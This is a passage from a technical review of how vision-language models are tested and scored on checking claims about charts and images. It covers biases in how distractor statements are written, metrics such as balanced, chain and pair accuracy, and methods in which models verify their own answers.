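COREVQA's statements are deliberately tricky. Chintapatla and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write the true statements and Claude 3 Opus to write the false ones because their statements were the hardest for other models to judge. The prompt for false statements suggests ways to mislead, such as vague counts, a plausible role given to the wrong person, or one or two wrong words in an otherwise correct sentence.

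With this division of labour, a model could learn to recognise who wrote a statement instead of checking it. The prompts also differ in style, since the one for true statements asks for concise claims with cautious qualifiers, while the one for false statements asks for a confident tone. Chintapatla and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of writers may introduce linguistic biases, but they report no blind baseline to measure how well a model could tell true statements from false ones by style alone.

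The statements also don't meet some of the other requirements. Each photograph has only one statement, so a true statement has no false partner. The statements average 30 words and often make several claims. Some of the suggested tricks produce statements that aren't definitely false. One is to describe something that a single photograph can't confirm, such as that a person has just finished climbing. Under the three-way scheme of visual entailment, such a statement is neutral rather than false.

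Chintapatla and colleagues labelled the whole dataset by hand. They first had the two models that wrote the statements label them, but those labels were only 89 percent accurate on a sample of 250. At that error rate, about 600 of the 5,608 labels would have been wrong. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 77.57 percent, less than six points above the score for always answering "false", and that many wrong labels could easily have hidden the difference.

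Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VeriSciQA*, avoided hand labelling by starting from what scientists had written about their own figures. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, takes paragraphs that refer to a figure and extracts single claims about what it shows.
2. It turns each claim into a question with a right answer.
3. GPT-4o, which sees the figure and the right answer, writes three wrong options.
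4. Models try to answer the question from different sources, and Li and colleagues keep it only if it passes three checks. A model must find the right answer from the paragraph, fail to find it from the caption alone, and find it from the figure and caption in at least two of three attempts.

The checks left 20,272 questions from 680,877 claims, or 3 percent. Li and colleagues examined 50 rejected questions for each check. They found the rejection justified for 36 at the paragraph check, 33 at the caption check and 41 at the figure check. Many of the good questions rejected at the caption check were lost because of lucky guesses, which are common with only four options.

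Losing good questions matters less than keeping bad ones. Human raters gave the surviving questions 4.49 out of 5 for factual correctness, compared with 3.96 for ArXivQA, an earlier dataset whose questions came from a model looking at the figures. Filtering also improved training results. A model trained on 20,000 unfiltered questions lost 0.37 points on average on outside tests, while one trained on the same number of fully checked questions gained 2.05.

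The caption check is weaker against cues in the wording. It removes a question if a model can already answer it without the figure, but it can't find patterns that a model would learn only by training on thousands of these questions. One likely source of such patterns in VeriSciQA is that DeepSeek-V3 wrote the right answers and GPT-4o wrote the wrong ones.

### Reusing true statements

Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, measured how much a model can learn from such patterns. Each question is about what a particular road user is doing, such as changing lanes or reversing, in a ten-second clip of traffic seen from above. Google's Gemini 2.5 turned the correct label into a sentence and wrote three wrong options. Kulgod and colleagues checked a sample for giveaways such as length or jargon.

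They then trained a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on these questions and tested it with the video blanked out. It was right 91.9 percent of the time, or 66.9 points above chance. On a sample of the same questions, human experts who could watch the video scored 88.7 percent.

To remove the cues, Kulgod and colleagues kept the right answers and replaced the wrong options with right answers from clips that show a different manoeuvre, changing only the name of the road user. Each sentence could now be right for one clip and wrong for another, so its wording no longer revealed its label. The blind score fell to 27.9 percent, 2.9 points above chance. Chao and colleagues had proposed the same rule about reusing right answers nine years earlier.

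| Source of the wrong options | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no video (%) | Trained model, no video (%) | Trained model, with video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Gemini 2.5 | 38.1 | 91.9 | 93.8 |
| Right answers from other clips | 20.0 | 27.9 | 75.7 |

The middle column leaves out questions with "not visible" as an option, because a model given a blank video tends to choose it. The first column shows how much an ordinary blind test would have missed. Gemini, which had written the options, was only 13.1 points above chance without the video. The last column suggests that the original 93.8 percent depended a good deal on the wording. The new questions could still be learned from the video, since a more thoroughly trained version reached 92.1 percent.

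This result comes from one task and one small model, and Gemini may have had little experience with video from above. But Brown and colleagues found a similar effect in a larger model. Training it on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates raised its score by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 points without it.

Reuse works most easily when the possible labels form a short list and exclude one another. If a car is reversing, a borrowed sentence saying that it is making a U-turn must be false. But a true premise borrowed from another chart, such as "the chart has a legend", may also be true of this one. It also helps if the labels are about equally common, as the manoeuvres were in Kulgod and colleagues' data. If most charts in a dataset are line charts, "the type of chart is line" is a good guess even without seeing the chart.

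A borrowed statement can also fit its new question badly. *SUREON* (2026), a dataset of questions about surgery videos, found that reused answers were hard for a trained blind model to exploit, but an untrained one could still exploit them. For charts, a borrowed axis title such as "Hypoxia sensitivity index" is plausible alone but implausible beside a premise that says the legend lists agriculture, industry and services.

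Even a well-matched pair can reveal the answer if the model sees both versions together. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that kept each scientific claim the same and minimally changed the table or figure so that it no longer supported the claim. The best systems got 98.1 percent of the pairs right, but the top six systems all used the fact that exactly one version in each pair supported the claim. The best system that judged each version separately scored 24.3 points lower.

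When a premise has several distractors, a model may be able to pick out the true premise without the image. Suppose it sees "the bar for 20 °C stands at 72", "the bar for 15 °C stands at 72" and "the bar for 20 °C stands at 64". The first shares 72 with the second and 20 °C with the third, while the second and third share only the template, so both must have been made from the first.

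## Scoring single premises and whole chains

The simplest score for a model that judges premises is premise accuracy, the share of premises it judges correctly. What this number means depends on how many of the premises are true. Let π be the share of true premises, T the model's accuracy on the true ones and F its accuracy on the false ones. Then:

premise accuracy = π × T + (1 − π) × F

RealCQA-V2's test set has 51,007 premises. By cse-ai-lab's count, 13,056 are true and 37,951 are false, so accuracy on false premises counts almost three times as much toward the overall score as accuracy on true ones. A program that always answers "false" scores 74.4 percent.

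Ahmed and colleagues tested seven models that had not been trained on the premises. Two are commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other five belong to InternVL, a family of open models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the number before the "B" in their names gives their size in billions of parameters. All seven came out in 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their scores reflect that generation of models. Only two of the seven scored higher than the program that always answers "false".

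### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy gives true and false premises equal weight, whatever their numbers:

balanced accuracy = (T + F) / 2

Always answering "true" or always answering "false" now scores 50 percent. Guessing at random also scores 50 percent on average, even when the judge favours one answer, because the judge still accepts true and false premises equally often.

| Model | Premise accuracy (%) | On true premises (%) | On false premises (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
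|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.33 | 81.11 | 74.69 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4o | 66.16 | 69.85 | 64.89 | 67.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 58.13 | 83.60 | 49.36 | 66.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.19 | 60.24 | 72.27 | 66.3 |
| InternVL3-9B | 72.93 | 47.64 | 81.64 | 64.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 60.92 | 69.36 | 58.02 | 63.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 75.93 | 27.71 | 92.52 | 60.1 |
| Always "false" | 74.40 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 |

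Gemini 2.5 Pro stays in first place, but InternVL2-8B drops from second place to last. It had scored almost as well as Gemini because it answers "false" most of the time, which is usually correct on this test, but it labels nearly three quarters of the true premises false. InternVL3-14B tends to answer "true" and rises from last place to third. The three models behind Gemini are within about a point of each other, so their order means little.

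Balanced accuracy can still hide practical differences between models. InternVL3-14B and InternVL3-8B have almost the same score, but the 14B model accepts about half of the false premises, while the 8B model accepts 28 percent. The 8B model is therefore better for catching false claims, so it is best to report T and F as well as their average. F may also overstate how well models check premises against the chart, since some of RealCQA-V2's distractors are absurd enough to reject without it.

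### Chain accuracy

An answer relies on all of its premises, so one can also ask how often a model judges every premise in a chain correctly. Let t be 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one. The product of the t's in a chain is 1 only if every judgement is correct, and chain accuracy is the average of that product over all S chains:

chain accuracy = (1/S) × Σ (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)

Ahmed and colleagues tested the models in two ways. In single mode, the model is given the chart with one premise at a time. In chain mode, it is given the chart with all the premises in a chain and returns a list of judgements. The table ranks the models by accuracy on true premises across the whole test.

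| Model | On true premises, whole test (%) | Premise accuracy in chains, single mode (%) | Premise accuracy in chains, chain mode (%) | Chain accuracy, single mode (%) | Chain accuracy, chain mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 83.60 | 75.42 | 80.42 | 34.63 | 11.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.11 | 74.36 | 78.34 | 32.45 | 24.03 |
| GPT-4o | 69.85 | 67.81 | 81.80 | 13.88 | 11.25 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 69.36 | 69.26 | 88.07 | 14.56 | 47.28 |
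| InternVL3-8B | 60.24 | 66.31 | 84.11 | 9.01 | 39.01 |
| InternVL3-9B | 47.64 | 54.41 | 92.15 | 2.59 | 79.15 |
| InternVL2-8B | 27.71 | 41.28 | 82.52 | 0.00 | 17.61 |

Showing the premises together raised premise accuracy for all seven models but chain accuracy for only four. InternVL3-9B's chain accuracy rose from almost zero to 79.15 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 32.45 to 24.03 percent. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that some models can use an explicit chain, while others verify many single premises but lose coherence across the whole chain.

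A separate table in their paper gives lower premise accuracies for chain mode, such as 61.08 percent instead of 78.34 percent for Gemini. The difference may come from using different chains or from counting missing replies differently.

### Are most of the premises in a chain true?

If most of the premises in chains are true, a model that tends to output "true" has an advantage on chains that it doesn't have on the whole test. The release doesn't include the share of these premises that are true, so the rest of this argument is inference.

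The examples suggest that it is high. Both premises in cse-ai-lab's sample record are true, and none of the nine chains that Ahmed and colleagues print in full contains an obvious distractor like "axis labeled as July".

The scores allow a rough estimate. InternVL2-8B accepts 27.71 percent of true premises and rejects 92.52 percent of false ones. Suppose it behaves the same way on the premises in chains, and let q be the share of those that are true. Its single-mode accuracy on them then gives:

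41.28 = q × 27.71 + (1 − q) × 92.52, so q ≈ 0.79

The same calculation gives 0.80 for InternVL3-9B and 0.76 for InternVL3-14B. For the other four models, T and F are too close for a stable estimate. Still, a share of 0.78 reproduces the single-mode scores of all seven models to within about five points. If only a quarter of the premises in chains were true, as in the whole test, InternVL2-8B should have scored about 76 percent instead of 41.

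Chain accuracy in single mode largely reflects how readily a model answers "true". Ranking the models by chain accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy on true premises, with only GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B out of place. Accuracy on false premises seems to matter little. InternVL3-14B accepts about half of all false premises, more than any other model, yet it has the highest chain accuracy in this mode.

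This makes InternVL3-9B's large gain in chain mode hard to interpret. The model may have used information from earlier premises, such as which axis is which, to judge later ones. Or it may have answered "true" to every premise because the statements fit together. If 78 percent of the premises are true, a model that always answers "true" has a premise accuracy of 78 percent, about the same as Gemini's in chain mode.

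Always answering "true" could get anywhere from 0 to 78 percent of chains right if all chains are equally long, depending on how the false premises are distributed. It gets most chains right if the false premises are concentrated in a few chains, and none if every chain contains one. Reporting T and F separately for chain mode, along with the score for always answering "true", would show how much of the increase is real.

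### Errors in a chain are not independent

Chain accuracy is lower than premise accuracy even when errors on different premises are independent. A model that judges each premise correctly 90 percent of the time then gets all eight premises of a chain right with probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. At 75 percent per premise, the probability is 0.10. A low chain accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model loses coherence. In single mode it is no evidence of this, because the model receives each premise separately and an early mistake can't affect a later judgement. Chain accuracy also tends to fall as chains get longer, so results from datasets with different chain lengths aren't directly comparable.

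Real errors aren't independent, because one mistake can cause several wrong judgements. For example, a chain about the seed chart might have eight premises: it is a bar chart, it has four bars, its axis starts at 40 percent, the four bars stand at 48, 60, 72 and 56, and the bar for 20 °C is the highest. A model that assumes the axis starts at zero will reject the premise about the axis and all four heights, so one mistake causes five errors in the chain.

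For 100 chains of eight premises, a premise accuracy of 90 percent means 80 errors in 800 judgements. If those errors fill ten chains completely, the other 90 chains are right. If each error falls in a different chain, only 20 chains are right. Chain accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 20 to 90 percent with the same premise accuracy. In general, for chains of n premises and a premise accuracy of a, chain accuracy lies between max(0, 1 − n(1 − a)) and a.

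In RealCQA-V2, Ahmed and colleagues found that models did well on most charts and much worse on a minority, which concentrates errors in fewer chains. But they also found that structure premises were the easiest and that comparisons and arithmetic were much harder. Because most chains end in a comparison, a model that does badly on comparisons will spread its errors across many chains and get many chains wrong by a single premise each.

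This may explain why GPT-4o, in chain mode, judged more premises correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro (81.80 percent to 78.34 percent) but completed fewer than half as many chains. If errors were independent, GPT-4o would have completed more. Its errors must be spread over more chains, perhaps because it keeps misjudging one kind of premise that appears in most of them. Checking this would require its accuracy for each template, which is also more useful to a developer than the chain score.

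### "Depth of Correct Premises" does not measure depth

For chains that a model doesn't complete, Ahmed and colleagues report a score called Depth of Correct Premises, or DCP. They describe it as how far the model gets through a chain before it fails. The formula measures something else:

DCP = the average, over all failed chains, of (correct premises in the chain / premises in the chain)

The percentage of correct premises in a chain doesn't depend on where the errors occur. A model that gets only the first of eight premises wrong scores 87.5 percent, and so does a model that gets only the last one wrong. A measure of depth would count only the correct premises before the first error, as a percentage of the chain, and give the first model 0 percent and the second 87.5 percent.

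DCP can also fall when a model improves, because it leaves out the chains that the model completes. Suppose a model gets seven of eight premises right in one chain and two of eight in another. Its DCP is 56.25 percent. If it then corrects its one error in the first chain, that chain is no longer counted and DCP falls to 25 percent. A change in DCP is therefore hard to interpret without the change in chain accuracy. The published table also marks Gemini's DCP as 5.70 points higher in chain mode, although it fell from 81.42 to 75.72.

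The definitions also allow a check on the published figures. Completed chains have all of their premises right, and failed chains have the share given by DCP. With C for chain accuracy, the average share of correct premises per chain must be:

C + (1 − C) × DCP

For Gemini in single mode, this comes to 87.5 percent, but the reported premise accuracy is 74.36. Some of the gap could arise because premise accuracy counts every premise equally, which gives more weight to long chains, where models may do worse. But the calculated figure is 17 to 19 percent higher than the reported one for every model in single mode, and such a steady ratio looks more like a difference in what was counted than an effect of chain length. The estimate that 78 percent of the premises in chains are true relies on these figures, so it is rough, but only a very large error would make true premises a minority.

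### Scoring true and false versions as a pair

Another way to keep a model from benefiting from a habitual answer is to score each true premise together with a false partner and give credit only if the model judges both correctly. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *VLM²-Bench*, use this rule in a test of whether models can link matching details across images. With t⁺ for the judgement of the true version and t⁻ for the judgement of the false one, the score over N pairs is:

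pair accuracy = (1/N) × Σ (t⁺ × t⁻)

A judge that ignores the content and says "true" with probability p gets both answers right for a pair of one true and one false premise with probability p × (1 − p). This is highest at 25 percent, when the judge flips a coin for each premise, and falls to zero if it always gives the same answer. A score well below 25 percent is therefore a sign that a model strongly favours one answer.

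In two of the tasks, a model sees an original picture and an edited one, and judges statements about what matches or what has changed. Four of the eight open models scored below 20 percent on both tasks. GPT-4o scored 37.45 and 39.27 percent, while people scored 95.06 and 98.11.

A third task asks whether two pictures show the same object or person, and pairs each statement with its negation. Zhang and colleagues give the score for guessing as 50 percent. That would be right for a model that guesses once and then answers the negation consistently, but a model that guesses separately each time would score 25 percent. GPT-4o's score of exactly 50 percent for pictures of people is therefore either equal to the score expected from guessing or twice that score, depending on which baseline applies.

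Ahmed and colleagues don't report pair accuracy, but it can't exceed the smaller of T and F. It also can't be lower than T + F − 100, because each wrong judgement makes a model fail at most one pair. For InternVL2-8B, whose premise accuracy was almost 76 percent, pair accuracy on RealCQA-V2 must lie between about 20 and 28 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it lies between 56 and 75 percent. A stricter rule could require a model to accept the true premise and reject all three of its distractors, which guessing would achieve one time in 16.

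Pairing could also fix the problem with chains that are mostly true. Each chain would get a copy in which a distractor replaces one premise, and a model would get credit only if it judged every premise in both versions correctly. Always answering "true" would then score zero. The model would have to judge the two versions in separate prompts so that it couldn't compare them.

### The same fact alone and in a longer description

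RealCQA-V2's two modes can't show whether a model has trouble combining facts, because chain mode also changes the reply format and may encourage "true" answers. *Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) isolates this problem better with SCoDA, a test of whether a model can detect the same false detail in a short sentence and in a full caption.

The captions describe 4,096 photographs from Visual Genome and each contain two to twelve facts. A fact is the presence of an object, one of its attributes, or its relation to another object. Each fact in a caption also has a short sentence containing little else. If a caption mentions a sofa, the test compares a short sentence saying that the picture shows a sofa with the same sentence using "chair" instead, and separately compares the full caption with a copy in which "chair" replaces "sofa". The test has about 24,600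 full captions and 152,000 short sentences.

A model gets a comparison right if it scores the true version higher than the false one, so random guessing is right 50 percent of the time. For models that produce text, the score is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the sentence describes. A bias toward "yes" doesn't help a model, because it raises both scores.

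Gandhi and colleagues call the accuracy on short sentences recognition. They define the integration gap as the share of that accuracy lost in the full caption:

integration gap = 1 − (accuracy in full captions / accuracy in short sentences)

Accuracy on full captions is an average over single changes, so unlike chain accuracy, it doesn't automatically fall as more facts are added.

To keep models from identifying the false version by its wording, Gandhi and colleagues removed comparisons until three text-only models did no better than chance. One rates plausibility, one checks grammar, and the third, GPT-2, estimates how probable a text is. Before this step, GPT-2 rated the true version as more probable in up to 75 percent of comparisons of one kind. The balancing kept only 27 to 45 percent of the questions, depending on the type of caption. As with SugarCrepe, other text-only models may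 still pick up cues that these three did not.

Three people then judged the same random sample of about one percent of the questions. They chose the true version 94.1 percent of the time for full captions and 93.8 percent for short sentences, so people showed no integration gap. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.77 for full captions and 0.86 for short sentences.

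Several of the 15 models tested are versions of CLIP with extra training meant to help them understand such combinations. The table compares three of them with the original CLIP. Accuracy in full captions can be calculated from recognition and the gap.

| Model | SugarCrepe (%) | Short sentences (%) | Full captions (%) | Integration gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | 81.0 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 2.28 |
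| NegCLIP | 85.0 | 72.8 | 70.6 | 3.02 |
| CE-CLIP | 87.0 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 3.72 |
| CLIC | 84.0 | 70.8 | 71.3 | −0.75 |

CE-CLIP made the largest gain on SugarCrepe, but its integration gap is wider than the original's. It became better at recognising single facts, but only part of that improvement carried over to full captions, where it gained two points. CLIC gained less on SugarCrepe and on single facts, but it did better than CE-CLIP on full captions. A developer who chose between the two using only SugarCrepe would have picked CE-CLIP, the weaker model for long descriptions.

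The models that produce text recognised far more facts, between 86 and 90 percent, and had gaps of 0.18 to 1.75 percent. The smallest gap, for Qwen3-VL-8B, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their gaps also stayed fairly stable as captions grew longer, while those of most of the CLIP-like models widened. On this test, combining facts adds few errors for the models that produce text, and most of their errors already appear in the short sentences.

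Long descriptions can be hard even when the gap is small. In a separate set of 82,200 questions, a model had to pick the true caption from five, where the four false ones changed facts of a single type. Accuracy at spotting a changed object fell by 1.1 to 4.3 points for each additional object in the caption. For attributes, the drop was 2.6 to 5.7 points per additional attribute. Adding facts of another type usually made little difference. The pattern for relations was less consistent.

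If the same holds for charts, a premise that lists twelve months or ten data series should be harder to check than one that combines a title, a value and a colour. However, Gandhi and colleagues tested only photographs, with synthetic captions.

### Consistency in current models

The models tested in RealCQA-V2 and VLM²-Bench are now old. Current models make far fewer errors on simple questions, but requiring several right answers still lowers their scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, some with images. One asks how many of the mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each family of four questions has one original and three variations in wording, objects or layout, as *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains.

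The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant of a question, they averaged 85.8 percent. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent. Much of the drop comes from multiplying probabilities, since four independent answers that are each right 97 percent of the time are all right only 89 percent of the time.

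These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

Across all 18 models, 73 percent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. This suggests that current models' premises about what an image shows are still worth checking, even when the models reason well from them, although the exam isn't a test of charts.

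## Checking a model's own answer before accepting it

RealCQA-V2 can label its premises because people annotated its charts. A new chart that a user uploads has no such annotations, so another model call has to check the answer. That call can go to the model that gave the answer or to a different one. The checking model can also be wrong, and it will miss a mistake whenever it misreads the image in the same way as the answering model.

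### One true/false question per candidate

Hu and Liu (2026), in *Binary Verification for Zero-Shot Vision*, turn a question into a list of candidate answers and have the model judge each one separately. No training is needed. For the seed chart, the method would work like this:

1. List the candidates, which are the four temperatures.
2. For each candidate, show the model the chart with a claim such as "the most seeds germinated at 15 °C" and ask whether it is true or false.
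3. If the model answers "true" for exactly one candidate, accept that candidate. If it answers "true" for several, ask a multiple-choice question with only those. If it answers "true" for none, ask a multiple-choice question with all four.

The claims work as matched distractors for one another, since they differ only in the temperature and exactly one is true.

Hu and Liu tested this mainly with GPT-4o and an older open model, CogVLM. In the three RefCOCO tasks, the model has to choose which of the boxes that a detector has drawn on a photograph contains the object a phrase describes. In Spatial-Map, it has to identify the direction of one place on a map from another. In Spatial-Grid, it has to identify the animal in a given cell of a grid. In Jigsaw, it has to decide which of two pieces, if either, completes a picture.

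| Task | Model | One multiple-choice question (%) | Majority vote over repeats (%) | True/false questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | GPT-4o | 62.1 | 63.6 | 71.7 |
| RefCOCO+ | GPT-4o | 59.6 | 60.2 | 67.1 |
| RefCOCOg | GPT-4o | 62.2 | 62.6 | 64.8 |
| Spatial-Map | GPT-4o | 78.3 | 78.7 | 84.5 |
| Spatial-Map | CogVLM | 25.5 | 25.7 | 31.3 |
| Spatial-Grid | GPT-4o | 92.2 | 93.7 | 95.0 |
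| Spatial-Grid | CogVLM | 52.1 | 55.2 | 58.8 |
| Jigsaw | GPT-4o | 51.6 | 45.2 | 52.8 |

The true/false questions helped in every row. Extra calls alone don't explain this, because majority voting also uses several calls and gained much less.

But most of the improvement over an open question came from the first step. GPT-4o was right on only 8.4 percent of RefCOCO when it had to give the coordinates of a box itself, compared with 62.1 percent when it could choose from a list. Drawing visible grid lines on the Spatial-Grid images raised its multiple-choice score from 47.2 to 92.2 percent, and the true/false questions then added 2.8 points. In a maze task, where there are too many possible paths to list, grid lines raised accuracy from 16.5 to 68.7 percent. Having the model also check that each cell on its path was open raised accuracy to 75.7 percent.

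On Jigsaw, the gain was small at first, but adding an instruction to answer "false" if uncertain raised the score to 56.8 percent. Liu and Hu (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that the test has only 150 puzzles, each run eight times. The repeats show that the scores are stable on these puzzles, but they are weak evidence of how the model would score on new ones.

### How far to trust a lone "true"

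Suppose there are four candidates and the model accepts the right one 90 percent of the time and each wrong one 10 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, the chances of a lone "true" are:

right candidate only: 0.9 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.656

one wrong candidate only: 0.1 × 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² ≈ 0.024

A lone "true" therefore occurs 68 percent of the time, and it is right 0.656/0.680, or 96 percent, of those times.

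GPT-4o did worse than this on RefCOCO. It accepted exactly one candidate as true for 41.0 percent of the items, and that candidate was correct 80.8 percent of the time. These items were also easier, since GPT-4o got 72.4 percent of them right when asked a single multiple-choice question. For another 45.5 percent of the items, it accepted several candidates. Removing the rejected candidates before asking the multiple-choice question raised accuracy on those items from 58.2 to 71.7 percent. Weighted by how often each case occurs, removing rejected candidates accounts for about 6.1 of the 9.6 points gained, and accepting a single candidate accounts for 3.4.

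The 96 percent also depends on the errors being independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the model matches each bar on the seed chart with the temperature label to its left. It will then reject "the most seeds germinated at 20 °C" and accept the same claim about 15 °C. Two of its four replies are wrong, but the four are still consistent with each other because exactly one is "true".

Suppose a model checks candidate answers for 100 images with the same error rates as before. It rejects the right candidate on 10 images and accepts wrong ones 30 times in total. In the worst case, it accepts exactly one wrong candidate on each of those 10 images, and the other 20 wrong acceptances fall on 20 different images. That leaves 80 images with a lone "true", which is right on 70 of them, or 87.5 percent. In the best case, the model never accepts a wrong candidate alone, so a lone "true" is always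 right. The error rates on single candidates therefore do not determine how reliable the model's answer is.

Liu and Hu's theoretical argument for the method has the same weakness. For two candidates, let q₁ be the chance that the model accepts the right one, q₂ the chance that it accepts the wrong one, and p the accuracy of a multiple-choice question. They give the accuracy of the whole procedure as:

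q₁(1 − q₂) + q₁q₂p + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)p

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.1, the model would need to answer a multiple-choice question correctly 98.8 percent of the time to match this procedure. But the formula assumes that the two replies are independent. If the model accepts the wrong candidate exactly when it rejects the right one, the procedure is right 90 percent of the time, and a multiple-choice question is better if the model answers it correctly more than 90 percent of the time.

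### When answerer and verifier make the same mistake

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often models miss their own errors. They had six fairly small open models answer questions about medical images from five datasets, then asked each model in a fresh prompt whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers.

A model that accepts almost anything would also produce this result. To separate such leniency from a bias toward a model's own answers, Jin and colleagues had each of six models judge the wrong answers of all six without being told which model wrote them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six models were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for other models' errors. A model that accepts 60 percent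 of other models' errors would accept about 78 percent of its own at the lower figure and 93 percent at the higher one.

Jin and colleagues had the models solve the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. In 79.0 percent of cases, the models made the same error or one compatible with it. Most of the problem therefore comes from the model misreading the image the same way both times, rather than from the proposed answer swaying the verifier.

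Asking a narrower question worked better. Suppose a model answers "20 °C" and a second attempt, made without seeing the first, gives "15 °C". A fresh call then receives only the chart and a neutral question that distinguishes between the two answers, such as which of two bars is taller. A fixed rule compares its reply with the original answer. In a trial on the medical images, this method caught 23.9 percent of the wrongly accepted answers, but it also withdrew acceptance from 12.1 percent of the correct ones. It can't help when both attempts give the same answer, as they usually do when the model is wrong.

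Missed errors also persist when the verdicts are used as feedback. Over five rounds of answering and checking, the models corrected only 1.5 to 5.9 percent of their initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary pictures, since five of the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. Jin and colleagues didn't test charts separately.

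A different model is less likely to repeat the answerer's mistake, but it may still be too lenient. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models judge feedback on students' programs. Most models accepted over 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. A majority vote of all 14 caught only 19.2 percent. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four models judged it invalid raised the share caught to 30.9 percent, while still accepting 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. A panel of lenient models can therefore still miss most errors, though this task involved no images.

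*When to Rethink* (2026) found that no verification prompt consistently worked best across tasks for vision-language models, so a prompt that catches errors on photographs may need testing again on charts.

### Checking the visual claims behind each step

A longer solution can depend on several readings of an image. A process reward model, which scores each step, may give a high score to a well-reasoned step based on something that isn't in the image. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that rewarded a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" in a solid that had none.

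Their method, Explicit Visual Premise Verification, checks the readings separately from the reasoning:

1. The answering model writes its solution in steps and states the visual claim that each step relies on, or "null" if the step doesn't use the image.
2. Another model, the extractor, receives the image and the question but not the solution. It lists the numbers, relations and structures it sees, each with a confidence between 0 and 1.
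3. A program compares the claims with the extracted facts and gives each claim a support score p between 0 and 1.
4. The program combines the supports into one reliability score r for the whole solution.
5. A judge scores each step between −1 and 1, and the program scales the scores of the steps that use the image according to r.

The comparison in step 3 is fairly loose. If a model gives the bar for 20 °C as 64 percent and the extractor reads 72, the difference is 12.5 percent of the model's figure, which is within the 15 percent tolerance. The false claim therefore gets full support, scaled only by the extractor's confidence. The claim that the axis starts at zero would get no support if the extractor reads 40. A claim that the program can't parse gets 0.5.

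For M claims, the reliability is a geometric mean:

r = exp((1/M) × Σ log(ε + pⱼ))

Here ε is one millionth, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A geometric mean falls sharply if any one claim has little support. For example, supports of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05 have a geometric mean of 0.35 and an arithmetic mean of 0.63.

The gate then turns r into a multiplier:

α(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (r − 0.5)))

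new score = α(r) × old score, for steps with a visual claim

A reliability of 0.35 gives a multiplier of 0.18, so a step's score falls from 0.80 to about 0.15. With the arithmetic mean, it would fall only to 0.63.

When reliability is low, the gate moves both positive and negative scores towards zero. For example, a step that the judge scored at −0.80 rises to −0.15. Because r applies to the whole solution, one misreading of the image also weakens the scores of steps based on correct readings.

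### Does the gate help?

Wang and colleagues tested the method on VisualProcessBench, a set of solutions to visual problems, mostly mathematical, with a label for each step. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect steps. The six judges below were general-purpose models.

| Judge | Alone | With the method | Parts of the test that got worse |
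|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.51 | 65.45 | none |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.19 | 59.99 | none |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 62.77 | 64.91 | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.13 | 68.64 | none |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.22 | 59.26 | MMMU (−2.29), MathVision (−1.00) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.57 | 54.29 | WeMath (−2.12), MMMU (−0.88) |

All six judges improved overall, probably because their prompts included the extracted facts and not because of the gate. These judges label a correct step 1 and an incorrect step −1. The gate multiplies the label by a positive number, which can't change its sign, so with a threshold at zero the gate can't change a verdict.

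The gate can matter when the size of the scores counts, as in reranking. There, a model writes eight solutions to each problem and the method picks the one with the best combined step scores. Wang and colleagues trained their own judge for this test and compared it with VisualPRM, an earlier process reward model, using solutions from three sizes of InternVL2.5. The table gives the overall scores.

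| Answering model | Single solution (%) | VisualPRM's choice of eight (%) | Choice by Wang and colleagues' method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.84 | 41.40 | 41.67 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 37.23 | 45.80 | 46.75 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 45.44 | 50.70 | 55.22 |

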